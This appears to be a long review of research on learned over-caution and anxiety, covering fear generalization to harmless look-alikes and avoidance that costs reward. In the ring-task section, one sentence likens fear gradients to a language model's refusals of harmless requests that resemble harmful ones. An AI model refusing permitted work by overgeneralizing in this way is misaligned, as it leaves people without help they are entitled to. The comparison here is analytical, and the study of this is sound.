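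### Whether people fall into such traps

There is some evidence of the hot stove effect outside mathematical models. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, describes findings that people take fewer risks as they gain experience, which makes sense if more experience gives each option more chances to turn out badly. People also underestimate how trustworthy others are, and those who avoid strangers rarely discover the mistake. Dittmar and Duchin found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. However, the hot stove effect may not explain their caution, since they may have learned something true about debt that luckier managers had not.

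Laboratory experiments can rule out such explanations, because the experimenter decides what is safe. Li and Gureckis describe a game in which "friendly bees" add points and "dangerous bees" subtract them, and players learn whether a bee is dangerous only if they choose it. Suppose only bees that are both large and dark are dangerous. After a few bad encounters, a player might decide to avoid all dark bees. She would then never learn that small dark bees earn points.

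Large dark bees are always dangerous and small dark bees are always harmless, so bad luck plays no part in this trap. The player mistakenly pays attention to only one of the two features, so she also avoids harmless bees that resemble the dangerous ones. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, found that people reliably fall into this kind of trap, even when the experimenters change the task in ways that should help.

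The finding has held up well. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two successful ones. In one, the effect of showing people only the results of their own choices was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original experiment. Liu et al. (2025) add that the trap persists even when people have many chances to test their rule, and substantially reduces what they earn.

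Children seem less susceptible to learned over-caution. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren took more chances than adults in a similar task and learned more accurately how the task worked. This fits the fox model, in which animals with longer to live should explore more, although children may also explore for other reasons.

The evidence about anxious people is much less clear. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* found that people with clinically high anxiety and depression were initially more likely than healthy people to choose an option in order to learn about it, although the simplest prediction is that anxious people explore less. When the researchers induced bodily feelings of anxiety, the patients explored less than before, while the healthy volunteers did not change. People with anxiety may be curious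 when they are calm and stop exploring when they feel afraid. If so, they would stop just when they meet the thing they most need to learn about. But the sample combined anxiety with depression, and the researchers call their results mixed.

The model also suggests that a bad start in life should leave people more cautious. Lloyd, McKay and Furl reported in 2022 that adults with adverse childhood experiences explored less in a simulated apple-picking game. A replication in Transparent Replications' *Report #13* did not reproduce the main finding, although the difference was in the same direction. Even a clear result would go beyond the model, because learning to fear burrows gives the fox no reason to become cautious about unrelated things such as apple trees.

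Many laboratory tests measure the wrong kind of avoidance. Ball and Gunaydin (2022) point out in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* that volunteers in these tests often learn to avoid something that really is unpleasant. That is a useful skill, and being good at it doesn't show that a person would also avoid something safe.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, being afraid of badgers doesn't make the fox any more likely to meet one. Meacham and Bergstrom note that such a simple model cannot explain cases where anxiety brings about the failure a person fears. A student who has done badly in one exam may be so nervous in the next that she does badly again. Bergstrom and Meacham describe how panic can grow in a similar way when a patient mistakes her racing heart for a medical emergency and becomes more frightened. More experience would not correct these fears, because it can appear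 to confirm them, as the second exam does for the student.

This also limits what the model can explain about treatment. It implies that an over-cautious fox would recover if forced to dig, and Meacham and Bergstrom point to the success of exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear. But some people face what they fear every day without recovering. A socially anxious pupil who has to go to school meets the people she fears all week, and an ideal learner in her position would soon have enough evidence to change her mind.

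Another limit is that every fox is identical at birth, so luck alone decides which become too cautious, whereas people differ before anything happens to them. *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning* describes psychologists' more common view that an event such as failing an important exam does lasting harm mainly to people who were already vulnerable. Part of that vulnerability may be a difference in how they learn. *The impact of social anxiety on feedback-based go and nogo learning* cites experiments in which socially anxious people were better than others at learning to avoid negative feedback. If such people update too strongly after a bad result, then in the model they would give up after fewer badgers than the optimal rule allows, and more of them would end up trapped.

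Researchers disagree about whether this is so. According to *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a review, some experiments find that anxious people learn at unusual rates, others that they are slow to adjust their learning when conditions change, and others find no connection. Temperament could also amplify the effect of bad luck. A fox that stopped after a single badger would have a one in three chance of giving up in a good environment, so a small difference in temperament would make it three times as likely to give up because of bad luck.

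The model also assumes that a badger never kills. The claim that too little fear corrects itself depends on this, since a reckless fox must survive its first badger to learn from it. If some badgers were deadly, reckless foxes would still become rare, but partly because they had died. The model also assumes that the environment never changes, so it leaves out what a fox that has given up would lose by not noticing that the badgers had left.

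Finally, the foxes show only caution, and never more than the evidence supports. Bergstrom and Meacham acknowledge that anxiety disorders can be so distressing that people attempt suicide, which is far beyond anything natural selection could favor. They suggest that feedback loops may explain the severity. In discussing depression, they also raise the possibility that the best rule is too complicated to evolve, so animals rely on rougher rules that go wrong more often.

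## Experiments on fear of harmless look-alikes

In the first version of the fox model, every burrow looks the same, so whatever the fox learns at one burrow applies to all of them. The office worker who panicked in a lift has a harder problem, because she has to decide whether other lifts, and perhaps trains and small meeting rooms, are similar enough to be dangerous too. In 2008, the psychologist Shmuel Lissek and colleagues introduced a laboratory task that measures how far fear spreads to similar things, using rings on a screen instead of lifts.

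Lissek, Rabin and colleagues (2010) explain how a single panic attack could grow into panic disorder if fear spreads widely. After an attack, a person may come to fear similar places and the bodily signs of panic, and then anything that makes her heart beat faster, such as exercise or climbing stairs. Each new feared thing becomes another reminder of panic.

### The ring task

A volunteer sits in front of a screen with an electrode on her left wrist. Rings of ten sizes, from 2 to 4.7 inches across in steps of 0.3 inches, appear one at a time for eight seconds each. For half of the volunteers, the largest ring is the threat cue and the smallest is the safety cue. The cues are reversed for the other half, in case people find large rings more alarming in themselves. The shock lasts a tenth of a second, and volunteers rate it as "highly uncomfortable but not painful".

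The task has three phases:

1. The threat cue and the safety cue each appear six times without any shocks, which shows whether people respond differently to the two rings before they have learned anything.
2. Each cue appears 12 times. A shock follows the threat cue on nine of those occasions and never follows the safety cue.
3. The eight rings of intermediate size appear as well, and none of them ever brings a shock. The threat cue still brings one half of the time, because otherwise the volunteer's fear would fade during the test.

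The researchers average the intermediate rings in neighboring pairs, which gives four steps between the threat cue and the safety cue.

The experimenters measure fear in two ways. On half of the trials, the volunteer hears a burst of loud noise through headphones four or five seconds after the ring appears. People blink at a sudden noise, and they blink harder if they are already afraid. Electrodes under the left eye record how strongly the muscle contracts. On the other half of the trials, the question "Level of risk?" appears, and the volunteer presses a key for no risk, moderate risk or high risk. She goes by gut feeling, and the computer records how long she takes. Some other experimenters also measure skin conductance with electrodes on two fingers.

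Of these measures, the risk rating is the closest to a threat estimate. A strong blink is harder to interpret because it could come from a high threat estimate or from giving harm a lot of weight.

In healthy people and animals, the generalization gradient falls steeply over the first two or three steps away from the threat cue and then levels off. A shallower curve means fear has spread further. A curve that stays high even at the safety cue suggests a general fear of the laboratory. One could draw a similar curve for a language model's refusals, running from harmful requests to harmless ones that resemble them.

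No one tells the volunteers that the intermediate rings are safe. A volunteer who sees a 4.4-inch ring for the first time, after several shocks paired with the 4.7-inch one, has good reason to expect another shock. The researchers compare patients with healthy people rather than calculating how quickly her fear ought to fall, so "overgeneralization" in these experiments means generalizing more than healthy people do.

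### Panic disorder and generalized anxiety disorder

Lissek and colleagues gave the task to 19 patients with panic disorder and 19 healthy volunteers. The table shows how much harder each group blinked at each ring than at the safety cue, in standard deviations.

| Ring | Patients with panic disorder | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat cue | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| Nearest pair | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Second pair | 0.66 | 0.37 |
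| Third pair | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Farthest pair | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Both groups had learned to fear the threat cue, and they responded about equally to the rings nearest to it. Healthy volunteers startled reliably more than at the safety cue only for the nearest pair of rings, while patients did so for the nearest three pairs. These counts are fragile because they depend on which differences reach statistical significance in groups of 19. A better test compares the shapes of the two groups' response curves. The shapes differed, but the evidence was modest (p = 0.03).

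Patients' ratings also fell less than healthy volunteers' between the threat cue and the nearest pair. Healthy volunteers took longer to rate the nearest pair than the threat cue, presumably because they were unsure about it. Patients rated both equally quickly, and Lissek and colleagues infer that they were equally certain of danger from both.

Generalized anxiety disorder is harder to explain this way because it has no particular feared object from which fear could spread. Lissek, Kaczkurkin and colleagues suggest in *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Is Associated With Overgeneralization of Classically Conditioned Fear* (2014) that fear spreads along chains of association. A man worried that a relative will get cancer may begin to worry when he sees the health section of a newspaper or a doctor on television.

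The experiment included 22 patients with generalized anxiety disorder and 26 healthy volunteers. The patients startled as strongly at the two rings most similar to the threat cue as at the cue itself, while the healthy volunteers startled much less at those rings. The patients' risk ratings also fell more gradually as the rings became less like the cue. Ten of the patients also had social anxiety disorder. When they were excluded, the remaining patients' startle responses followed the same pattern but no longer differed significantly from those of the healthy volunteers, which may only mean that 12 patients are too few. An earlier experiment by another group found no sign of overgeneralization in the behavior or pupil size of patients with generalized anxiety disorder.

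### How well the finding holds up

*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper, van Dis and colleagues, 2022), one of two meta-analyses that appeared that year, pooled 16 experiments, two of them unpublished. These compared 439 people who had anxiety-related disorders, or similar symptoms short of a diagnosis, with 428 others. The anxious groups generalized fear significantly more. The size of the difference did not vary significantly with the disorder, the sample or the method, but 16 experiments with an average of 27 anxious participants each could easily fail to reveal such variation.

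The other meta-analysis is *Fear one, fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022). According to *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, the plan for a later study, both meta-analyses found a modest but consistent difference between anxious people and controls. They probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be. A modest average difference also means that many patients have gradients much like those of healthy people.

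People's reported anxiety often doesn't match their physiological responses. Neueder, Andreatta and Pauli (2019), in *Contextual Fear Conditioning and Fear Generalization in Individuals With Panic Attacks*, placed people in two virtual-reality settings. Something unpleasant happened at unpredictable moments in one setting and never in the other. Compared with 22 healthy people, the 21 people who had panic attacks overgeneralized their anxiety in their ratings but not in their physiological responses.

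The results for social anxiety disorder are weaker still. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Overgeneralization of conditioned fear in patients with social anxiety disorder*, suspected that shocks are the wrong threat for people who mainly fear other people's judgement, so they replaced the rings with faces. One neutral face turned angry and made a contemptuous remark, such as "you are good for nothing!", while another stayed neutral and said something like "banana is yellow". They then showed 26 patients and 25 healthy volunteers blends of the two faces and asked them to rate how likely a contemptuous remark was, from 1 to 3.

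Patients rated the third pair of blends, which looked more like the safe face than the threatening one, at 1.36 and the safe face itself at 1.15, a statistically significant difference. Healthy volunteers rated them at 1.16 and 1.11, and that difference was not significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that patients may tend to overgeneralize. But a significant difference in only one group does not show that the groups differ, and there was no significant difference between them in the overall analysis of the ratings. The researchers had also excluded 12 potential controls who had no diagnosis but scored high on social anxiety or depression, so the remaining controls were calmer than ordinary people.

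Startle, heart rate and skin conductance showed no overall effects during the test. We can learn little about generalization from this, because neither group had a stronger bodily response to the threatening face than to the safe one, so there was no bodily fear to generalize. An earlier experiment by Ahrens and colleagues, which used a scream as the threat, also found no robust evidence of overgeneralization in social anxiety disorder.

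Researchers can turn a set of blinks or ratings into a measure of generalization in many ways. Yannik Stegmann of the University of Würzburg points out that studies differ so much in how they do this that they are hard to compare. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* reports simulations in which rescaling the raw responses changed some common measures.

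### Three explanations for a shallow gradient

A patient may fear the ring most like the threat cue because she can't tell the two apart. She may instead see the difference but still think a similar ring is likely to bring a shock. Or she may expect shocks from everything. These explanations can produce the same result, as in an invented example where the threat cue brings a shock half of the time in the test phase.

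| Person | At the nearest ring | Average threat estimate, nearest ring | Threat estimate, safety cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteer | Mistakes it for the threat cue 20% of the time and otherwise feels safe | 10% | 0% |
| Patient who sees the rings as more alike | Mistakes it for the threat cue 60% of the time and otherwise feels safe | 30% | 0% |
| Patient who expects similar rings to be dangerous | Mistakes it 20% of the time and otherwise still expects a shock with 25% probability | 30% | 0% |
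| Patient who expects shocks from everything | Mistakes it 20% of the time and adds 20 percentage points to every estimate | 30% | 20% |

All three patients have the same threat estimate for the nearest ring, but they need different help. Practice in telling rings apart should help the patient who confuses them. It would do little for the patient who already sees the difference, because she needs to learn that similar rings are safe.

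People who expect shocks from everything will rate even the safety cue as risky, and there is good evidence that many patients do this to some extent. During training, the patients with panic disorder rated the safety cue at 1.60 on the three-point scale and the blank screen at 1.81, compared with 1.15 and 1.28 for the healthy volunteers. In the test phase, they rated the risk higher than the volunteers did whatever was on the screen. Patients with generalized anxiety disorder also gave higher ratings than healthy people to the safety cue and the blank screen during training, but not to the threat cue. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* cites later meta-analyses in which anxious people responded more strongly than others to safety cues.

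At least some of the patients' excess fear in these ratings must come from what they expect, not from poor eyesight. The smallest ring is less than half as wide as the largest, so nobody is likely to mistake one for the other.

A general expectation of danger could also flatten the gradient of the ratings. Healthy volunteers rated the threat cue 2.72 out of 3 on average during training. Someone who feels more at risk from every ring can therefore raise her ratings of the other rings much more than her rating of the threat cue. Her gradient would look shallower even if her fear had not spread.

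This problem largely doesn't affect the startle results. Lissek and his colleagues scored each blink relative to that person's own average and variability, so someone who blinks hard at everything gets the same scores as someone who blinks weakly at everything. Uniformly stronger startle therefore can't explain the shallower startle curves. But with this scoring, the startle data can't measure how frightened the patients were overall.

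The ring task doesn't test whether patients see the intermediate rings as more alike. Lissek and colleagues discuss animal experiments in which conditioning changed how the brain represented a threat cue, making it less distinct from similar cues. They also propose that patients may instead see the difference a moment too late. In this account, any ring that resembles the threat cue briefly alarms everyone, and a closer look normally calms them. People with panic disorder fear the feeling of fear itself, so their alarm may grow too fast for the closer look to stop it.

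Decision times give mixed evidence on whether anxious patients feel more doubt than healthy people. Patients with panic disorder or generalized anxiety disorder rated the nearest rings faster than healthy people did, as if they had no doubt. The socially anxious patients in Lee and colleagues' experiment took longer than healthy people to decide about the ambiguous and safe faces, which suggests more doubt.

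Experience may correct the problem in panic disorder. The patients distinguished the threat cue from the safety cue poorly during training, but as well as healthy people by the end of the test. Lissek and colleagues conclude that these patients can learn the difference, but slowly, and suggest that therapy with enough practice at telling real panic cues from look-alikes might help. People with generalized anxiety disorder may find it harder. Cooper, Grillon and Lissek (2018) report in *Impaired discriminative fear conditioning during later training trials differentiates generalized anxiety disorder* that these patients still distinguished the cues less well than healthy people late in training, while patients with panic disorder did not differ from healthy people.

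### Separating what people see from what they expect

Separating perception from expectation requires measuring how well each person can tell the cues apart. In *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018) first measured how different two flower-like shapes had to be for each of 26 volunteers to distinguish them 75% of the time. The volunteers took this test under threat of shock, in case fear affected their eyesight, and couldn't compare the shapes side by side.

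In the main task, some shapes were dangerous and usually brought a painful shock, while others were safe. Occasionally a harmless look-alike appeared, which differed from a dangerous shape just enough for the volunteer to detect the difference 75% of the time. The volunteer could press an escape button to prevent any shock on that trial, but every five presses brought one extra shock later. Each press therefore added the equivalent of a fifth of a shock, so by the *C*/*H* rule pressing was worthwhile whenever the chance of a shock was above 20%.

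On average, the volunteers pressed the button for about 82% of dangerous shapes, 22% of look-alikes and 4% of safe shapes. Mistaken perception alone could explain why they avoided some look-alikes, because someone who mistakes a look-alike for a dangerous shape a quarter of the time will avoid it about a quarter as often as a real one.

Some look-alikes lay between a dangerous shape and a safe one, while others lay on the far side of the dangerous shape. Volunteers avoided the two kinds unequally, even though both were equally easy to confuse with the dangerous shape. Confusion alone should have produced equal avoidance, so the difference suggests that what volunteers had learned about one shape also changed how they valued similar shapes.

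Norbury and colleagues compared three models of how the volunteers learned. All three use prediction errors to update the value of each shape, with an assumed 25% chance that people confuse a look-alike with a dangerous shape.

- In the simplest model, confusion is the only source of generalization.
- In the next model, each outcome also changes the values of similar shapes, by an amount that falls off along a bell curve. A shape one standard deviation away on that curve gets 61% of the change, and a shape two standard deviations away gets 14%.
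- The last model uses two bell curves, one for harmful outcomes and one for safe outcomes.

The model with two curves fitted best, both in the laboratory and for 482 people who did a similar task online, where they lost 10 cents instead of receiving a shock. The curve for harmful outcomes was far wider than the one for safe outcomes, with an average width of 0.75 against 0.03 in the laboratory and 0.70 against 0.06 online. If lifts work the same way, one panic attack would make many lifts seem dangerous, but one uneventful ride would make only that lift seem safe. Volunteers in general showed this difference in widths, so it can't by itself explain why some people are more anxious than others. The experiment was also better suited to measuring how far fear spreads from dangerous shapes than how far reassurance spreads from safe ones.

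The online volunteers who scored higher on a trait anxiety questionnaire had a wider curve for harmful outcomes (p = 0.009; the researchers set the threshold at 0.010 because they tested several questionnaires). The curve for safe outcomes was unrelated to anxiety. This supports the idea that anxious people can tell cues apart but generalize harm to more of them. However, the association was weak, with trait anxiety accounting for only about 1% of the variation in width, judging by the reported test statistic.

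Norbury and colleagues also couldn't measure each person's eyesight online, as they had in the laboratory, so they based the look-alikes on average performance in a pilot study. The online volunteers pressed the button for 63% of look-alikes and about 28% of safe shapes, far more than in the laboratory. Some may have sat far from the screen or paid little attention. If anxious volunteers were worse at telling the shapes apart, their confusion could have appeared in the model as a wider spread of value. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people generalize for reasons beyond perception, but weaker evidence that this is what distinguishes anxious people.

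The two processes may also affect each other. While the laboratory volunteers did the main task in a brain scanner, activity in the primary visual cortex of some of them became more similar for look-alikes and dangerous shapes. These people avoided look-alikes more, and the next day they tended to be worse at telling the shapes apart. Others changed in the opposite direction, and the group's average ability to tell the shapes apart did not change significantly. The link between brain activity and this ability comes from an exploratory analysis of 26 people. If it is real, some people come to see harmless and dangerous shapes as more similar because they have learned to fear the dangerous one.

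### Which comes first

Overgeneralization might make people vulnerable to anxiety disorders, or it might develop after they become ill. Years of expecting panic may change how a person responds to a laboratory that gives electric shocks. Lissek and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because all their patients already had panic disorder.

Testing young people brings the experiment closer to the start of the illness. The socially anxious patients in Lee and colleagues' experiment were 25 on average, well past the median age of onset for their disorder. Reinhard, Mittermeier and colleagues (2023) studied younger patients in *Fear conditioning and fear generalization in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders*. Estimates of how many people in that age group have an anxiety disorder range from 5.3% to 17%. But the patients in this study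 were already ill, so comparing them with healthy children still can't show whether any difference in their fear of look-alikes began before the disorder or after it.

Other experiments study people who have anxious traits but no diagnosis. In *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits*, Kaczkurkin and Lissek (2013) screened 470 students and gave the ring task to 28 with many obsessive-compulsive symptoms and 31 with few. The startle gradients of the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then regrouped the same students by how much they tended to overestimate threats. Students who overestimated threats more showed a smaller drop in startle from the threat cue to the nearest rings. After training, they also reported more anxiety about both the threat cue and the safety cue, so they may also have been more fearful in general.

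*Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* cites studies in which adults without a diagnosis generalized fear more if they were high in trait anxiety, neuroticism or discomfort with uncertainty. These associations may depend on how researchers analyze the data. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* cites recent work in which only a small share of the plausible ways to analyze fear-conditioning data produced a measure that correlated with anxious traits. Even a solid correlation wouldn't show whether the traits or the stronger generalization came first, since people with anxious traits may already have spent years avoiding things.

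The most direct test is to measure the gradients of people who are still healthy and see who later becomes ill. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* sets out such a study, which will follow adolescents and adults over time. If shallow gradients predict later disorders, they could still be a by-product of something earlier, such as a wary temperament.

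## Experiments on avoidance that costs reward

Volunteers in the ring task lose nothing by fearing a harmless ring, unlike the office worker who loses a job by staying out of lifts. To study avoidance that involves a loss, researchers need tasks in which avoiding a threat means giving up a reward. In the Geller-Seifter test, for example, pressing a lever brings a rat both food and electric shocks, so the rat can avoid the shocks only by giving up the food. Anti-anxiety drugs typically make rats press more, which is one reason to think the test measures something like anxiety.

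The test can't show why a rat holds back. The rat may expect a shock from nearly every press, or it may expect few shocks but strongly dislike each one. In studies of people, researchers fit a mathematical model to a long series of choices to try to separate how likely a person thinks harm is from how much that person cares about avoiding it.

### Coins and screams

Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, adapted the rat test for people. A volunteer at home, wearing headphones, chooses between two pictures 200 times. The risky picture can bring a coin, a scream mixed with a high-pitched tone, both, or neither, while the safe picture can bring only a coin or nothing. Coins add to the volunteer's pay. The risky picture brings a coin about half the time and the safe picture about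 a third of the time, but these chances drift, as does the chance of a scream. Volunteers know that the chances change, but they have to discover that only one picture brings screams.

Someone who always chose the safe picture would give up roughly 30 of the 100 or so coins that the risky one offers. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because there is no correct number of coins to give up to avoid a scream, and they may think avoiding the screams is worth the loss. The task can therefore show that anxious people give up more reward for safety than others do, but not that they give up too much.

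The researchers recruited British adults online, without selecting them for mental health. They first analyzed data from 369 people, then registered their predictions and repeated the experiment with 629 others. In both samples, participants chose the risky picture 52% of the time on average, but some almost never chose it and others almost always did.

### How the model separates expectation from weight

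The model assumes that a volunteer keeps a running estimate of how likely each picture is to bring a coin and how likely it is to bring a scream. After each choice, she uses her prediction errors to correct the estimates for the picture she chose, counting a coin or scream as 1 and its absence as 0. She has one learning rate for coins and another for screams. She then combines her estimates into a value for each picture:

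value = reward sensitivity × chance of a coin − punishment sensitivity × chance of a scream

Her estimated chance of a scream is her threat estimate, and her punishment sensitivity is her harm weight. She usually chooses the picture with the higher value. If the risky picture's value exceeds the safe one's by *d*, she chooses the risky picture with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)).

Suppose a volunteer thinks the risky picture has a 70% chance of a coin and a 40% chance of a scream, while the safe picture has a 40% chance of a coin. Her reward sensitivity is 4 and her punishment sensitivity is 2. The safe picture is worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to her, and the risky one is worth 4 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.0, so she is more likely to choose the risky one.

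| Volunteer | Estimated chance of a scream | Punishment sensitivity | Value of risky picture | Value of safe picture | Chance of choosing risky picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Doubled punishment sensitivity | 40% | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Doubled threat estimate | 80% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 40% |

Doubling either her punishment sensitivity or her threat estimate reverses her preference, so a single choice can't separate the two. A series of choices can help, because only the threat estimate changes with experience. With a learning rate of 0.3, one scream raises an estimate of 40% to 58%, and a quiet trial then lowers it to 41%. With a learning rate of 0.6, the estimate rises to 76% and then drops to 30%. A fast learner becomes more avoidant after a scream, but this soon fades if she tries again and hears no scream. Someone with high punishment sensitivity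 is more cautious at every level of risk.

The model does not fully separate overestimating threat from being sensitive to punishment. Suppose a volunteer learns at a normal speed but always believes that screams are twice as likely as they are. The model calculates her threat estimate from the screams she has heard, so it would count her extra caution as punishment sensitivity. Asking volunteers how likely they thought a scream was would solve this problem, but the researchers asked only how unpleasant the sounds were and how anxious the volunteers had felt.

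### What went with anxiety

Volunteers rated their anxiety during the task at 21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 50. More anxious volunteers chose the risky picture less often and so earned fewer coins. This difference grew when screams became more likely. Both findings held in the second sample.

The table gives the rank correlation between anxiety during the task and each fitted quantity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A lower sensitivity ratio means harm counts for more relative to reward.

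| Fitted quantity | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ratio (reward ÷ punishment) | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Punishment sensitivity alone | Not significant | 0.08 |
| Learning rate for screams | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Ratio of the two learning rates | Not significant | Not significant |

Volunteers who were more anxious gave screams more weight relative to coins (a higher sensitivity ratio) and updated their expectations about screams more slowly (a lower learning rate). In a statistical analysis, the sensitivity ratio accounted for at least four times as much of the link between anxiety and avoidance as the learning rate did. Yamamori and colleagues conclude that the relative weight, not the speed of learning, explains why anxious volunteers avoided more.

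The effect is small, since anxiety accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how much people avoided. The direction of causation is also unclear, because volunteers rated their anxiety after the task. Someone who particularly hates screams would avoid them and also feel anxious while waiting for one, so giving more weight to screams could cause the anxiety rather than result from it.

Volunteers also set their own volume, within limits, so some probably heard louder screams than others. When the researchers controlled for how unpleasant each person found the sounds, anxious volunteers still avoided more, but the sensitivity ratio no longer significantly explained the link between anxiety and avoidance. Anxious volunteers may have given the screams more weight partly because they found them more unpleasant.

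The result also may not extend to anxiety disorders. People with more anxiety symptoms felt more anxious during the task, but their symptoms had no significant link with their choices or with any fitted parameter in either sample. Only 16% of the first sample and 20% of the second had symptoms severe enough to suggest clinical anxiety, which may be too few people to reveal a difference.

### Holding still when action would help

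An experiment with patients points to a different cause. In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017) tested 58 healthy people and 43 unmedicated patients with anxiety, depression or both. Participants learned by trial and error whether to press a key when each of four symbols appeared. The right response usually won 10 points for two of the symbols and usually prevented a loss of 10 points for the other two. In each pair, the right response was to press the key for one symbol and not to press it for the other. During some blocks, a red screen meant that an electric shock might come at any moment, whatever the participant did.

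Pavlovian bias makes people hold still when they see the symbol for which pressing the key prevents a loss, so they lose points. The fitted model measures this bias separately from the learning rates and the sensitivities to reward and punishment. The bias was stronger in the patients (p = 0.042), and it was the only parameter that differed between the groups. A heavier harm weight could not have produced this pattern by itself, because someone who minded losing points more would have had more reason to press.

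The patients and the healthy group differed clearly when shocks were possible (p = 0.006) but not in the safe blocks (p = 0.17). Mkrtchian and colleagues conclude that stress makes the bias worse in patients. But the patients' own bias did not rise significantly from the safe blocks to the threatened ones, so the evidence comes from comparing their change with the healthy group's. Most patients had depression as well as generalized anxiety disorder, and six had depression alone. The strength of the bias was not reliably related to reported anxiety.

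Some pull toward avoidance is normal. In *Overcoming Automatic Behavioral Tendencies in Approach‐Avoidance Conflict Decisions*, Chen, Reutter and colleagues (2025) had 75 volunteers use a joystick to approach or avoid cues. The volunteers were slower to approach a cue that predicted something unpleasant than to avoid it.

### Avoiding a harm that no longer counts

People may also keep avoiding a harm after being told that it can't hurt them. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) gave 192 online volunteers a game in which each of two keys might produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. Only one color counted on each trial, so either a gold circle won a point or a black circle lost one. The screen showed the current rule throughout each choice, so nobody had to remember it.

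On trials where only gold circles (wins) counted, volunteers still tended to avoid the key that had recently produced a black circle (a loss). They were better at ignoring gold circles when only black ones counted. They also tried harder to win points when gold-only trials became common, but didn't relax their avoidance when losses became rare.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that volunteers did this to save mental effort, by keeping one goal active instead of constantly switching between two. In simulations, a player who always avoided black circles but pursued gold ones flexibly lost as few points as a fully flexible player, but won fewer. The shortcut would therefore suit someone who cares mainly about avoiding losses. Lack of information can't explain the behavior, because the game showed what both keys would have produced. A heavy harm weight is also a poor explanation, because when a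 black circle loses no points, multiplying that loss by a large number still gives zero.

The connection with anxiety is tentative. Volunteers who worried more showed more of this persistent avoidance, but the link was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other symptoms and for how people played in general (p = 0.04). Without those adjustments the p-value was 0.16, and with a stricter correction for testing several symptoms it was 0.08. Physical symptoms of anxiety showed no such link.

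### Paying to avoid a harmless signal

People with anxiety disorders often avoid signals of harm, such as a lift or a crowded train, that may no longer predict any harm. The psychologist Andre Pittig and his colleagues study what people will give up to avoid such signals. In Boschet, Scherbaum and Pittig (2022), *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics*, 40 healthy volunteers learned that an electric shock usually followed an orange triangle and never followed a purple hexagon. For another 40, a harmless tone replaced the shock.

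The volunteers then made 324 choices between two offers. One paid 25 cents and always led to the hexagon. The other paid between 28 and 250 cents, with a stated chance of seeing the triangle. The money was hypothetical. The volunteers received no more shocks, but were not told that the shocks had ended.

Volunteers who had received shocks took the larger reward 63.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the others. On average, they turned it down about 67 more times than the others did, giving up between 3 and 225 cents each time. Their avoidance faded slowly. The researchers estimated that they took the larger reward 54% of the time when they first saw each pair of offers and 71% of the time when they saw it for the sixth and last time. Some avoidance was reasonable at the start, when a shock could still have followed the triangle, but it became harder to justify after hundreds of triangles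 and hexagons had appeared without a shock.

Larger rewards reduced avoidance only modestly. The reported estimates imply that, among volunteers who had received shocks, raising the chance of the triangle by 35 percentage points cut the odds of taking the larger reward to about a sixth. Raising the reward by 67 cents increased those odds by about half across both groups. The chance of the triangle also began to affect volunteers' mouse movements about an eighth of a second before the size of the reward did. Boschet and colleagues interpret this as fear having more influence than reward. The comparison depends on the amounts offered, though, and real money or larger sums might have had more influence.

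Patients with anxiety disorders seem to respond less to a competing reward than healthy people do. Boschet and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment in which Pittig's group compared such patients with matched healthy people. When avoidance meant giving up little, the two groups avoided about equally. When it meant missing a reward, the healthy people avoided less, but the patients did not. The patients had learned which choices brought rewards and which brought threats as easily as the healthy people had, so poor learning probably doesn't explain the difference. This is better evidence than the coin-and-scream task that patients weigh threat against reward unusually, but they would make the same choices whether they feared the harm more or wanted the money less.

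### When costly avoidance spreads

People also give up rewards to avoid things merely related to a threat. *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge* describes an experiment in which volunteers could draw cards from a high-reward or low-reward deck. They avoided the high-reward deck when its cards led to examples of a category, such as animals, that the experimenters had earlier paired with electric shocks.

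Avoidance can spread to things related in meaning, as well as to things that look alike. In *Taxonomic and thematic generalization of safety behaviors*, Wong, Zaman and Verheyen taught 74 students that a shock often followed one word, such as "beer", and never followed another, such as "suitcase". The students then used a slider to choose how much protection they wanted. Each percentage point of protection cost 1% of a small hypothetical reward, which was set near the smallest sum for which that student would accept a shock. Students chose about 17 points more protection for new words related to the threatening word than for new words related to the safe one. They protected themselves slightly more against similar things, such as vodka, than against associated ones, such as a party. The evidence that trait anxiety affected this spread was mixed.

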